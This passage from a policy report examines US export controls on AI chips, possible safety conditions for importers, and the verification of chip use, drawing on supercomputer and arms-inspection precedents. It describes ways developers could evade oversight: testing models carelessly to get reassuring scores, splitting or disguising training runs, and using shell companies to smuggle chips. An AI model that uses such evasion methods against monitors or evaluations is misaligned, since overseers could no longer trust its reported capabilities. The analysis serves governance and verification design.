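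However, the rule stayed in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to judge for themselves how much of it to follow. For a year, it was unclear whether the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that BIS received questions about whether it did, and on 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that it did.

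In May 2025, according to Reed Smith, BIS issued guidance on diversion, advising sellers to vet their customers, obtain end-use certificates and look closely at data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. BIS also warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips.

The administration then tried inducements, and in July 2025 President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order. The programme invites groups of companies to propose packages of American chips, data centres, models, security and applications for foreign buyers, and offers federal help with financing. Packages must comply with existing export controls. The programme's main aims are to spread American technology and standards and to reduce other countries' reliance on those of US rivals.

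The Pax Silica declaration of December 2025 covers the supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and AI infrastructure. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign it, and India and the UAE joined in early 2026. Signatories agree to reduce risky dependencies, encourage investment in one another's supply chains and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is not binding, does not guarantee anyone chips, and sets no standard for testing AI models.

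BIS sent a new licensing rule, "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Press reports that month described a draft in which the requirements for buyers increased at about 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. The smallest purchases would have had a fairly simple review, while the largest would have required the buyer's government to make security commitments and invest in American AI. The Diffusion Rule did not require importers to invest in the United States.

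### The rule of November 2026

The replacement that took effect on 19 November 2026 contained no country caps. According to Morrison Foerster, it formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. The limits on training and storing frontier models had relied on the same legal category as those controls, so the repeal removed the legal basis for the only terms that directly restricted AI development. BIS kept its worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made chips.

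The new rule restored the 2023 licence requirements and, citing the risk of diversion, extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Qualifying American companies in those five countries are exempt, though the exporter must report the sale. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. This gives host countries another reason to invite American operators.

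The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Data centres that share work as a single system count together towards this threshold. The requirement also applies if an operator starts serving such customers after receiving the chips.

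Data centres that already served these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's statements in the rule about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable. An operator that took on Chinese customers believing this was allowed may now have to defend that decision as well as change its business.

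### How the terms divide

The table sorts the general terms of each instrument, but officials can add other terms to individual licences. The entry for the March 2026 draft relies on press accounts because BIS never published the draft.

| Instrument | Diversion | Security | Investment | Political alignment | Model safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 licences | Licences for listed countries and Chinese-owned companies | None | None | Country group helps decide who needs a licence | None |
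| 2024 data-centre programme | Customer lists, usage reports, inspections | Site, cyber and staff controls | None | Government assurances; no prohibited suppliers | Assurance of "safe" use, undefined |
| 2025 Diffusion Rule | Caps, chip counts, limits on transfer | Certified data centres; guarded weights | US firms keep half their AI compute at home; limits on investing in China | No reliance on Chinese AI chips; human-rights terms | Limits on who trains large models and where; no testing |
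| AI Exports Program | Existing export controls | Security measures in each package | Federal help with financing | American technology and standards | None |
| Pax Silica | Protection of sensitive technology | Protection of infrastructure | Investment in partners' supply chains | Less dependence on countries of concern | None |
| March 2026 draft | Review increases with number of chips | Government commitments for largest purchases | Investment in American AI for largest purchases | Deals between governments | None reported |
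| November 2026 rule | Five more countries; control on serving Chinese companies | None | None | Exemption for American companies | None |

Almost none of the requirements concern model safety. None of the published instruments required developers to test models for dangerous capabilities or report the results to anyone. The two partial exceptions are the undefined promise of safe use in 2024 and the Diffusion Rule's limits on training, which BIS stopped enforcing and then repealed. Some security terms would still be useful to a safety regulator. Approved operators had to keep records of how customers used their systems, including for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and these records could help show which developers were doing work that needed testing.

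### Why diversion comes first

In the Diffusion Rule, BIS put the theft of model weights first because it may be impossible to reverse. A thief can copy the weights indefinitely, and BIS warned that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model could do.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also favours these priorities. It directs BIS to restrict goods that would add significantly to other countries' military potential and to preserve America's technological lead. When BIS eased limits on some chip sales to China in January 2026, the terms it published in the Federal Register protected American buyers as well as national security. For each chip model, exporters could send China no more than half the number they sold for use in the United States, and Chinese buyers had to screen remote users.

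BIS's safety argument for the Diffusion Rule was that releasing frontier technology to the world in stages would give people time to understand each generation's risks and develop protections before the weights and the largest clusters spread. But delay makes models safer only if someone uses the time to test and improve them, and the rule did not require anyone to do so.

BIS was also reluctant to hold foreign data centres to stricter rules than American ones. Its terms for approved operators let them rent out computing power for running finished models, and said BIS would prohibit this only if equivalent limits applied in the United States. By the same logic, US officials would find it awkward to demand safety tests from a developer in Abu Dhabi that they did not require of one in Texas. A safety condition on exports would probably have to come after a similar domestic rule, which is the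 order Belfield and O'Keefe propose.

The human-rights terms suggest that export law would also allow safety requirements. Like a safety requirement, the ban on using chips for censorship concerns what customers do with them, and BIS included it because it regarded the abuse as a foreign-policy matter. BIS could have made the same case for requiring tests of models that might help someone build a biological weapon, a danger that the Diffusion Rule describes at length.

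Industry objected to the Diffusion Rule mostly over lost sales, and allied governments mostly over where it ranked them. A safety condition would have placed another burden on the same buyers, so it would probably have met at least as much resistance.

### What the reversals do to a buyer's expectations

In 2024, a Brazilian company could buy advanced chips without a licence. The Diffusion Rule would have required one for all but small purchases, within a national cap, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the rule in May 2025. Brazilian companies have needed a licence since November 2026. By contrast, BIS (2026) moved the UAE to the more favourable country group A:5 in July 2026.

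A Brazilian buyer might use the record to estimate *q* in the earlier model, the chance of a cut-off despite compliance. Washington announced tighter rules for Brazil twice between November 2023 and November 2026. Neither decision was a ban. If one such tightening in ten ended the buyer's supply, the risk would be just under 7% a year, or about 29% over five years, close to the 31% at which signing stopped being worthwhile in the illustrative case. If one in five did, the five-year risk would be about 51%. Two events are a very small sample, but the buyer has little other evidence.

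Relaxing the rules can also weaken the next condition. An operator that replaced its Chinese equipment in early 2025 to qualify for the larger limits spent money on an advantage that BIS abandoned a few months later, while a competitor that waited avoided the expense. Buyers that remember this will be slower to spend on compliance, especially if they expect easier terms to follow. In the model, the possibility of waiting raises *A*, the value of not signing.

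Joining an American initiative has not protected buyers from new requirements. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025 and was among the five countries added to the licence list eleven months later. Foreign governments also have difficulty knowing whose assurances to rely on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export rules, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule.

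Congress could make the terms more durable by putting them into law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they can be exported. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export-control law to foreign users who rent controlled chips over the internet. Both bills address diversion, and neither would require developers to test their models.

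Buyers can rely on the limits on Chinese access more than on any other part of American policy. The limits remained in place after the change of administration and the end of the Diffusion Rule, and BIS extended them in November 2026. An importer that cuts its ties with Chinese customers can expect Washington to still value this in five years. It has no comparable reason to expect a safety condition to last, so it might well agree to one and put off the expensive parts of complying.

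## Which AI safety practices could be made a condition and checked

A supplier that wanted safety terms as well as security terms would first have to decide what to require. Seven practices recur in laws, company policies and treaty proposals: publishing a safety framework, founding a national regulator, giving notice of large training runs, reporting incidents, testing models before release, securing their weights, and keeping dangerous weights from the public. For each, the supplier needs to know exactly what the importer promises, who could observe a breach, how a developer could fake compliance, and what compliance would cost.

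### Frameworks and national institutes

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer says which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone can check whether one exists. Sixteen companies committed to such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

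METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, looked for nine common elements in these policies. Three of the twelve companies are from middle powers. G42's policy contains all nine elements, as do OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The policy of South Korea's Naver contains five, and has neither capability thresholds nor measures to protect model weights. The policy of Canada's Cohere contains four. If the only condition were that a company publish a policy, all three companies would meet it.

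A developer can easily write a safety framework and then ignore it. The framework begins to affect conduct when someone can enforce it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish and follow their frameworks, so a developer that departs from its framework breaks the law. The drawback is that this legal duty gives developers a reason to make their promises vague.

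The importing government could also promise to found a regulator or an AI safety institute. Outsiders can check the statute, the budget and the number of staff, but a government could fake compliance by opening an office with no right to examine unreleased models. Salaries would cost little compared with a data centre, but specialists are scarce, and ministers may not want the office to delay the country's only large developer. A better term would specify what the office must be able to do, such as obtain a model before release and block the release if the model tests badly.

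The order of the steps also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American federal framework for presenting evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits as a list of duties. It argues that they form a sequence, with prerequisites that the proposal leaves out. For example, an importer that agrees to have its models audited next year needs competent auditors before then.

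### Notice of training runs and incidents

Belfield would begin with a duty to tell the government before a frontier training run starts. The usual trigger is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. As Scholefield and colleagues report, the EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set it at 10²⁶.

Training runs of this size are hard to hide from the companies that supply the chips and electricity. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and a run at the EU threshold takes about 2,900 for the same period. A developer could still evade the duty by splitting the work between cloud providers, claiming to be serving a finished model, or stopping just below the threshold.

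Belfield argues that the burden would be light, because only a few companies train frontier models, they do so once or twice a year, and they already assess risks when planning a run. That is persuasive for a simple notice, but less so for the later stage Belfield envisages, in which regulators would decide in advance whether to approve a run.

Incident reporting means telling the authorities within a set time when a model has caused serious harm or come close to it. SB 53 generally allows 15 days. The main difficulty is that the developer may be the only one who knows about an incident. For example, outsiders learned through the press about staff concerns over model security at OpenAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report, based on company emails, that these concerns went unheeded months before a hack of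 Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

An empty incident log could come from a careful developer or from one that doesn't report its incidents. Reporting already brings embarrassment and possibly lawsuits, so a supplier that cut off chips after a reported incident would soon receive fewer reports. A reporting condition would work better if it penalised concealment and left reported incidents to the national regulator.

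### Testing, weight security and release

A promise to test a model before release needs more detail than the other promises. The terms have to specify which version to test, which dangers to test for, who runs the tests, whether to test the model with the tools its users will have, and what result blocks the release.

The easiest way for a developer to fake a test for dangerous capabilities is to run it badly. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompts can significantly change a model's score. They also cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. But failure is evidence of safety only if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed. A developer that wants a reassuring result has an incentive not to try, and only seven of the twelve policies that METR reviewed say the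 company intends to draw out a model's full capabilities.

Outside testers would help, but each side has secrets to protect. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve sensitive security information that could leak to a partner. A supplier may therefore refuse to share its best tests for these capabilities with an importer, and the importer may refuse to hand over an unreleased model. Outside testing also requires specialist staff, delays the developer's release and exposes its trade secrets.

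Security of model weights is easier to specify. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels, ranked by the attackers each should stop. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company yet met the third, which should probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Auditors can inspect the defences and hire specialists to attack them, though a company can fix lapses just before a visit and a theft may leave no trace. Good security is expensive, but it protects the developer's property, so importers should resist it less. The Diffusion Rule had already made much of this security a licence condition.

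The last possible condition is a promise not to publish the weights of models that cross a danger threshold. A breach would be public, since anyone could download the model and test it, but the supplier could not undo it. A developer could also cheat before release by testing carelessly and declaring the model safe, or it could release the weights through a foreign affiliate. The condition would be a heavy burden for countries that have built their AI plans around open models, because their companies and universities would lose access to future releases as well as the right to publish their own.

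A developer could meet several of these terms without changing how it builds, tests or releases models. A framework nobody enforces, a regulator without powers and an incident procedure nobody uses exist only on paper. Weight security, release limits and tests that can block a release change what developers do, which also makes them more burdensome. Notice of training runs falls between these two groups. It is paperwork, but a regulator cannot test a model it does not know about. A supplier in a hurry will be tempted to settle for documents, because the importer can produce them quickly and officials can easily confirm that they exist.

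### Standards a supplier could borrow

A supplier would not have to draft its terms from nothing. The table compares five existing standards.

| Standard | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Twenty companies | Published safety frameworks | None |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Companies that sign it to show compliance with the AI Act | Risk tiers, model evaluations, security, incident reports | European Commission, under the Act |
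| California's SB 53, 2025 | Large frontier developers | Frameworks that developers must follow; incident reports | State attorney general |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above a compute threshold, among others | Risk assessment and reduction; incident monitoring | Science ministry |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Internal controls, monitoring, outside audits, board review | None |

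The EU Code gives an inspector the most to check. It requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. An inspector could compare a developer's test results with its published tiers. But the developer defines the tiers and could set them high to suit itself.

South Korea's act shows why it can be hard to judge whether a condition works. The country adopted the law without a safety condition on its chip supply. If a supplier now required such a law, South Korea would fully comply, but the requirement would not have changed what it did.

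The White House accord is the easiest to copy and has the least content. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists its deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the first audit deadline by signing a contract, which a foreign developer could also do within weeks.

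### Demanding abroad what is voluntary at home

One objection is that Washington cannot credibly require other countries to adopt safety practices that it leaves voluntary for American companies. President Trump called the September accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it and that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. A June 2026 executive order lets developers give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

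An importing government might therefore doubt that Washington would stop chip shipments over a rule it does not apply to its own companies. In the earlier model, that doubt weakens the incentive to comply even if inspectors catch every breach.

The American test would also be hard to export. The National Security Agency measures models' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark, and an importing government would struggle to write into law a standard it cannot read. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. Ropes & Gray also expect foreign developers' home governments to worry about sending models to an American intelligence agency.

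Defenders of a condition can reply that unequal terms have worked before. The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, while the five states it recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily. Nearly every country still joined, but the states without nuclear weapons also received promises of disarmament and access to peaceful nuclear technology. The precedent therefore suggests that a supplier can get unequal terms if it offers benefits in return.

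American developers also face state and EU rules that go beyond federal policy. Pillsbury notes that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, although a draft federal bill of June 2026 would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws. Most leading American developers are based in California, and those that sell in Europe must meet EU rules. The US government could ask importers to match what these companies already do. The Netherlands and South Korea, as suppliers with binding rules of their own, could make the same request.

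This reply works well for published frameworks and incident reports, which leading American companies already have to produce. It does not work for compulsory government testing before release or prior approval of training runs, because American law requires neither. The objection seems right for those terms, at least until Congress acts. The accord could be a step towards legislation, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

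### What nuclear inspectors can count

Even a supplier with strict rules at home would have to check whether importers were following them. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because they can learn a great deal without knowing anyone's intentions. According to Gomes, the IAEA's system tracks all the nuclear material in a state and supports the accounts with seals, cameras and inspections. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the agency treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough to make one possible. If that much goes missing, the state has to explain the loss, whatever its intentions.

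*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the IAEA's authority rests on physical evidence and that no equivalent exists for AI capabilities. Inspectors can count chips as they count centrifuges, but the same H100s can run a hospital's software or train a model that helps design a pathogen. A count would reveal a violation only if the condition limited the number of chips, as the Diffusion Rule's national caps did.

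The number of operations in a training run is the closest substitute for a quantity of plutonium, but it is a poor one because the number needed falls as algorithms improve. At the rate of algorithmic progress that CNAS estimates, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. A threshold fixed at today's level would miss it, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will remain just as dangerous. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) also caution, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may need little computing power, which would keep them well below any threshold.

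Released model weights have no nuclear counterpart. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists this among the limits of comparing compute with uranium, and adds that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. It also cites a more hopeful 2023 argument by Mauricio Baker that the difficulties could fall to a level nuclear inspectors have managed before if verification focuses on hardware and governments prepare the methods early. That seems plausible for finding large training runs, but hardware checks would not help much in judging the resulting models.

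### Checking claims about training

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the developer has described its declared work accurately, meaning that the model came from the stated training run and its test results are genuine. They also have to rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres. The analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

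Ruling out undeclared work in a known data centre requires records that account for nearly all of its computation. A site with 10,000 H100s running all year at 40% of full speed performs about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the records account for 90% of them, the remaining 1.3 × 10²⁵ or so are enough for a secret training run above the EU threshold.

Auditors could start with records that cloud companies already keep. Avellar and Grunewald propose adding up the computing power each customer received from allocation logs, bills and usage data, and think this could begin within about a year. They rate the method as moderately effective and fairly intrusive. They rate a simpler check, comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business, as having low effectiveness because a front company can invent a suitable business. Customers can also spread work over several providers, so those providers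 would need to share information for the audits to work. The United States has no system for accrediting export auditors, and BIS has few staff to do the audits instead.

Records show how much computing a customer bought, but an operator can falsify them, so several research groups are looking for physical evidence. Training usually alternates between bursts of calculation and pauses while the chips exchange results, which makes the power draw rise and fall about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for finding this rhythm with a meter outside the operator's control. In simulations, the method found nearly all undisguised training runs. Most attempts at disguise failed. The one that often succeeded over a few minutes usually failed over a day, and it made training much less efficient.

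These results are limited because the power data came from a model rather than a real multi-chip facility, and because the meter detects a repeating cycle that other kinds of work can also produce. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses electrical measurements from real chips, but Kimpson and colleagues expect that inspectors under a realistic agreement would rarely get such close access. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic between a group of chips and the outside world. The record provides raw evidence of what the chips did, which inspectors would still have to check against the rules.

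Inspectors cannot use any of these methods to determine whether a model is dangerous. Baker and colleagues point out that a state could prove it had kept to a compute limit or a maximum test score, and the rule might still fail to address the risk. They think governments could eventually build several independent ways to verify large-scale AI work, but that a determined state could probably evade the hardware-based ones until the technology improves considerably. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are available sooner, but their value depends on whether people are willing to talk. Site inspections need no new technology, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, and the most demanding kind of AI audit, designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible.

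Hidden data centres should be less of a problem in middle powers than in the United States or China, because middle powers import nearly all their advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes spot checks of manufacturers' and distributors' sales records, because even a secret government programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels. For a country that makes no AI chips, those records could give inspectors a fairly complete list of the chips to look for, except those that were smuggled or bought from suppliers not covered by the checks.

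## Checking how exported computers and chips are used

Sales records can show which chips a country bought, but a supplier needs end-use verification to find out where those chips are now and who is using them. An official checks the buyer before the sale, the exporter documents the delivery, an inspector visits the site, and analysts follow up on anything suspicious. If the evidence is good enough, the government imposes a penalty. The United States has done this for exported computers since the 1990s, which is the closest precedent for AI chips.

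### Supercomputers in the 1990s

India had accepted American supervision of a Cray supercomputer in the 1980s, but the first general system came in January 1996, when the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. The limits were set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Western Europe and Japan, in the first tier, needed no licences. Second-tier countries needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. The third tier held 50 countries that raised military or proliferation concerns, including India, Pakistan, China, Russia and the UAE. Their civilian buyers needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS, and buyers with military or weapons links needed one above 2,000. The fourth tier, which included Iran and Iraq, could buy almost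 nothing.

Exporters had to judge for themselves whether a third-tier buyer of a computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS was civilian. Within two years, 17 computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally. In November 1997 Congress passed a law requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third tier. The law also required Commerce to visit each of these computers after delivery. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

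GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that exporters shipped 390 such computers in the first year and Commerce completed checks on 104 of them, or 27%. Most of the unchecked computers were in China, which had bought 191. Commerce had checked only one of these, because Beijing refused visits until June 1998 and then allowed them only for sales with a Chinese end-user certificate. Commerce checked about half of the computers sold elsewhere, including 20 of 29 in India and 11 of 20 in the UAE, but not the one sold to Pakistan. Teams of two agents travelled for two or three weeks at a time and made one such trip to India.

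The inspectors' instructions would suit an AI data centre fairly well. Inspectors had to note the computer's serial number and any upgrade, find out who had remote access and why, and consider whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. Commerce rated all 104 completed checks favourable, but an unfinished check had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

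GAO's main reservation was that a visit confirms where a computer is but not how its owner uses it. The owner could run weather forecasts during the inspection and simulate a warhead the next day.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) examined the quality of the visits more closely, for all dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Between 2000 and 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern, attached conditions to 99% of them and checked 428. It rated 82% of these checks favourable, including 62 in which no agent had seen the item. About a quarter of the checks took place at the importer's office instead of the user's. Three-quarters of the agents who answered GAO's survey had no training in electronics, telecommunications or several other technologies that made up most of their work.

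Many buyers did not know what they had promised. Only 5 of the 25 companies GAO visited had a copy of their licence conditions, and one Indian company produced its sales contract when asked for them. Even after an unfavourable result from a visit, a company could still obtain licences, and Commerce officials said no closed enforcement case had begun with a visit.

In a more successful case in 2003, Commerce assembled a group of engineers, trained them for a day on a particular set of chipmaking tools and sent them to China, where they confirmed that the buyer was complying with its licence. Inspectors can check a technical condition if it is specific and they understand the equipment. In most of the visits GAO reviewed, either the condition was not specific enough or the inspectors did not understand the equipment.

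### Why the thresholds did not last

Commodity computers improved faster than export rules changed. Washington raised the third tier's civilian limit from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 28,000 in August 2000. By then, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), engineers had linked ordinary, uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India had a cluster, and another Indian facility, which Washington had blacklisted as a weapons risk, was advertising its own cluster design. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines no longer worked. It also reported that government and industry experts widely agreed that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure, because it did not account for clustering or accurately rate new processor designs.

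Two years earlier, GAO had criticised a Stanford University study for asserting without evidence that computers of this class were becoming uncontrollable. GAO's inquiries suggested that third-tier countries could not easily buy them from other suppliers without restrictions. That finding may well have been right, but clustering, which the Stanford study had also warned about, made it much less important. However, officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

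The parallel with AI is only partial. AI developers also link many processors, but the best of those processors are themselves export-controlled, and a rule can limit their combined TPP. A fixed limit could again lose its meaning, however. Each time the US government raised the MTOPS limit, it had to justify the new level to Congress, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the justification for the January 2001 increase inadequate as well.

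### How a check works now

The Commerce Department still runs the system for checking how exported dual-use goods, including AI chips, are used, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Two 2026 audits by the department's inspector general show where the system fails. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes the process more fully.

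1. *Pre-licence check.* Officials confirm that the buyer exists and could plausibly use the goods. They do this rarely, and only 54 of the 1,840 checks that BIS completed in fiscal year 2025 were of this kind.
2. *Delivery record.* The exporter supplies the licence, invoice and shipping documents, so that the inspector knows what should be there. In 111 of 157 checks that the auditors reviewed, supporting documents or evidence from the visit were missing from the bureau's case system.
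3. *Site visit.* Analysts choose which shipments to check, largely by searching millions of records by hand, and an export control officer goes to look. A "favourable" rating means the buyer is complying. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a breach, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused or had disappeared.
4. *Follow-up.* After an unfavourable result, an analyst should open a lead for investigators and put the company on a watch list. Seven of 38 unfavourable checks led to no such lead. Of 94 unverified ones, 15 never produced a watch-list entry, and one entry took almost two years.
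5. *Penalty.* BIS can fine a company, restrict its access to American goods or refer it for prosecution. A case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close.

The second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), looked at China and Hong Kong. BIS had opened 642 post-shipment checks there over five years, compared with more than nine million exports. Of these checks, 99 were still open when the auditors arrived, including 23 that nobody had carried out, and managers learned this from the auditors.

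Where BIS has no officer of its own, it may ask Commerce's trade-promotion staff to make the visit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) points out that someone who introduced an American company to a distributor may later have to inspect that distributor. BIS's own officers did about 88% of the checks in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, so this conflict of interest affects a minority of visits.

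Two other programmes cover weapons. The State Department's Blue Lantern checks arms that American companies export, and the Pentagon's Golden Sentry checks arms that the US government sells or gives away. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* summarises the latest Blue Lantern results, and GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) examines how violations are handled under Golden Sentry.

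| Programme | Who inspects | Recent activity | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce end-use checks | Mostly export control officers posted abroad | 1,840 checks in 73 countries, fiscal 2025 | 6% unfavourable and 14% unverified in 676 Russia-related checks, fiscal 2022–23 |
| Blue Lantern | Mostly embassy staff | More than 390 checks begun in 82 countries, fiscal 2025 | 27% of closed cases unfavourable |
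| Golden Sentry | Military cooperation staff at embassies | At least one routine check a quarter per office; yearly inventories of the most sensitive items | More than 150 possible violations on file in February 2025 |

Officials choose risky transactions to check, so these rates do not measure how common diversion is. They are also hard to compare, because the most common reason for an unfavourable Blue Lantern result in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, which Commerce would probably have recorded as unverified. The share of unfavourable Blue Lantern cases fell from more than a third in 2024, but with only about 350 cases a year, the change could be due to a different choice of targets.

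More staff would help. GAO found that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 without a long-term plan for how many it needed. The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put its defence-related work, which includes these checks, at $239 million, about twice the 2024 figure. But BIS must spread its inspectors over every kind of dual-use good, and the auditors' complaints were largely about records and supervision, which extra inspectors would not fix.

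### What India and Pakistan accepted

Governments have often objected to American inspectors on their soil. India kept US Commerce Department inspectors out of some facilities until 2003. The same issue arose when its navy bought a used American amphibious ship on terms that included American inspections and a restriction on offensive use. India's national auditor criticised those terms in 2008.

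In July 2009, during a visit by Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, India and the United States agreed on standard monitoring language for future American arms sales, replacing clauses negotiated contract by contract. According to press reports at the time, India accepted physical inspection but would choose the time and place. Opposition parties walked out of parliament, accusing the government of surrendering sovereignty. The government replied that it had only standardised terms India already accepted.

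India's control over the time and place of inspections matters less for counting equipment than for checking how it is used. An inspector can find that a missile is missing wherever India presents the stock, but one who arrives by appointment learns little about how the buyer normally uses the equipment. An AI supplier could probably accept similar terms for counting chips, but it would lose much more by accepting them for checking what a developer was training.

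Pakistan accepted far more intrusive terms for the F-16 fighters it ordered in 2006. John Hillen, an assistant secretary of state, told Congress that year that American personnel would be present to monitor security. Pakistan would keep the aircraft apart from those of other countries, count aircraft and munitions twice a year, and get American approval before flying the aircraft abroad. No one could have routine access to the aircraft alone.

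These terms were tested in February 2019, when Indian and Pakistani aircraft fought over Kashmir. India displayed fragments of an American missile that only Pakistan's F-16s could have fired, and said it had shot down one of the F-16s. *Foreign Policy* magazine reported that American officials had counted the aircraft and found none missing, although the Pentagon said it knew of no such investigation. A count could settle whether Pakistan had lost an F-16, but not whether Pakistan, which claimed self-defence, had misused the aircraft.

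In August 2019, according to *U.S. News & World Report*, a senior American official complained to Pakistan's air force chief that Pakistan had moved F-16s and missiles to unapproved bases. A resident monitoring team had not prevented the breach. Washington had approved $125 million for the team weeks before the complaint, and it continued its support afterward, approving another $450 million in 2022 to maintain the aircraft.

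GAO found similar weaknesses in Golden Sentry as a whole. The programme was not designed to detect misuse, and at least 12 of the possible violations on record were discovered through the news or social media. American law requires arms transfers to end, with some exceptions, once the president or Congress finds a substantial violation. But since 2019 the State Department has reported three violations to Congress, and it could not show that it had decided whether most of the others qualified. An importer of AI chips might reasonably expect the same leniency, at least if it was as useful to the American government as Pakistan was.

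### Smuggled chips and rented ones

AI chips are small, valuable and easy to resell. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors. The smuggler then shipped them to China. A site visit before the chips were shipped would have led to a favourable rating. CNAS notes that a shell company can be set up within days for a few thousand dollars, while exposing one can take years.

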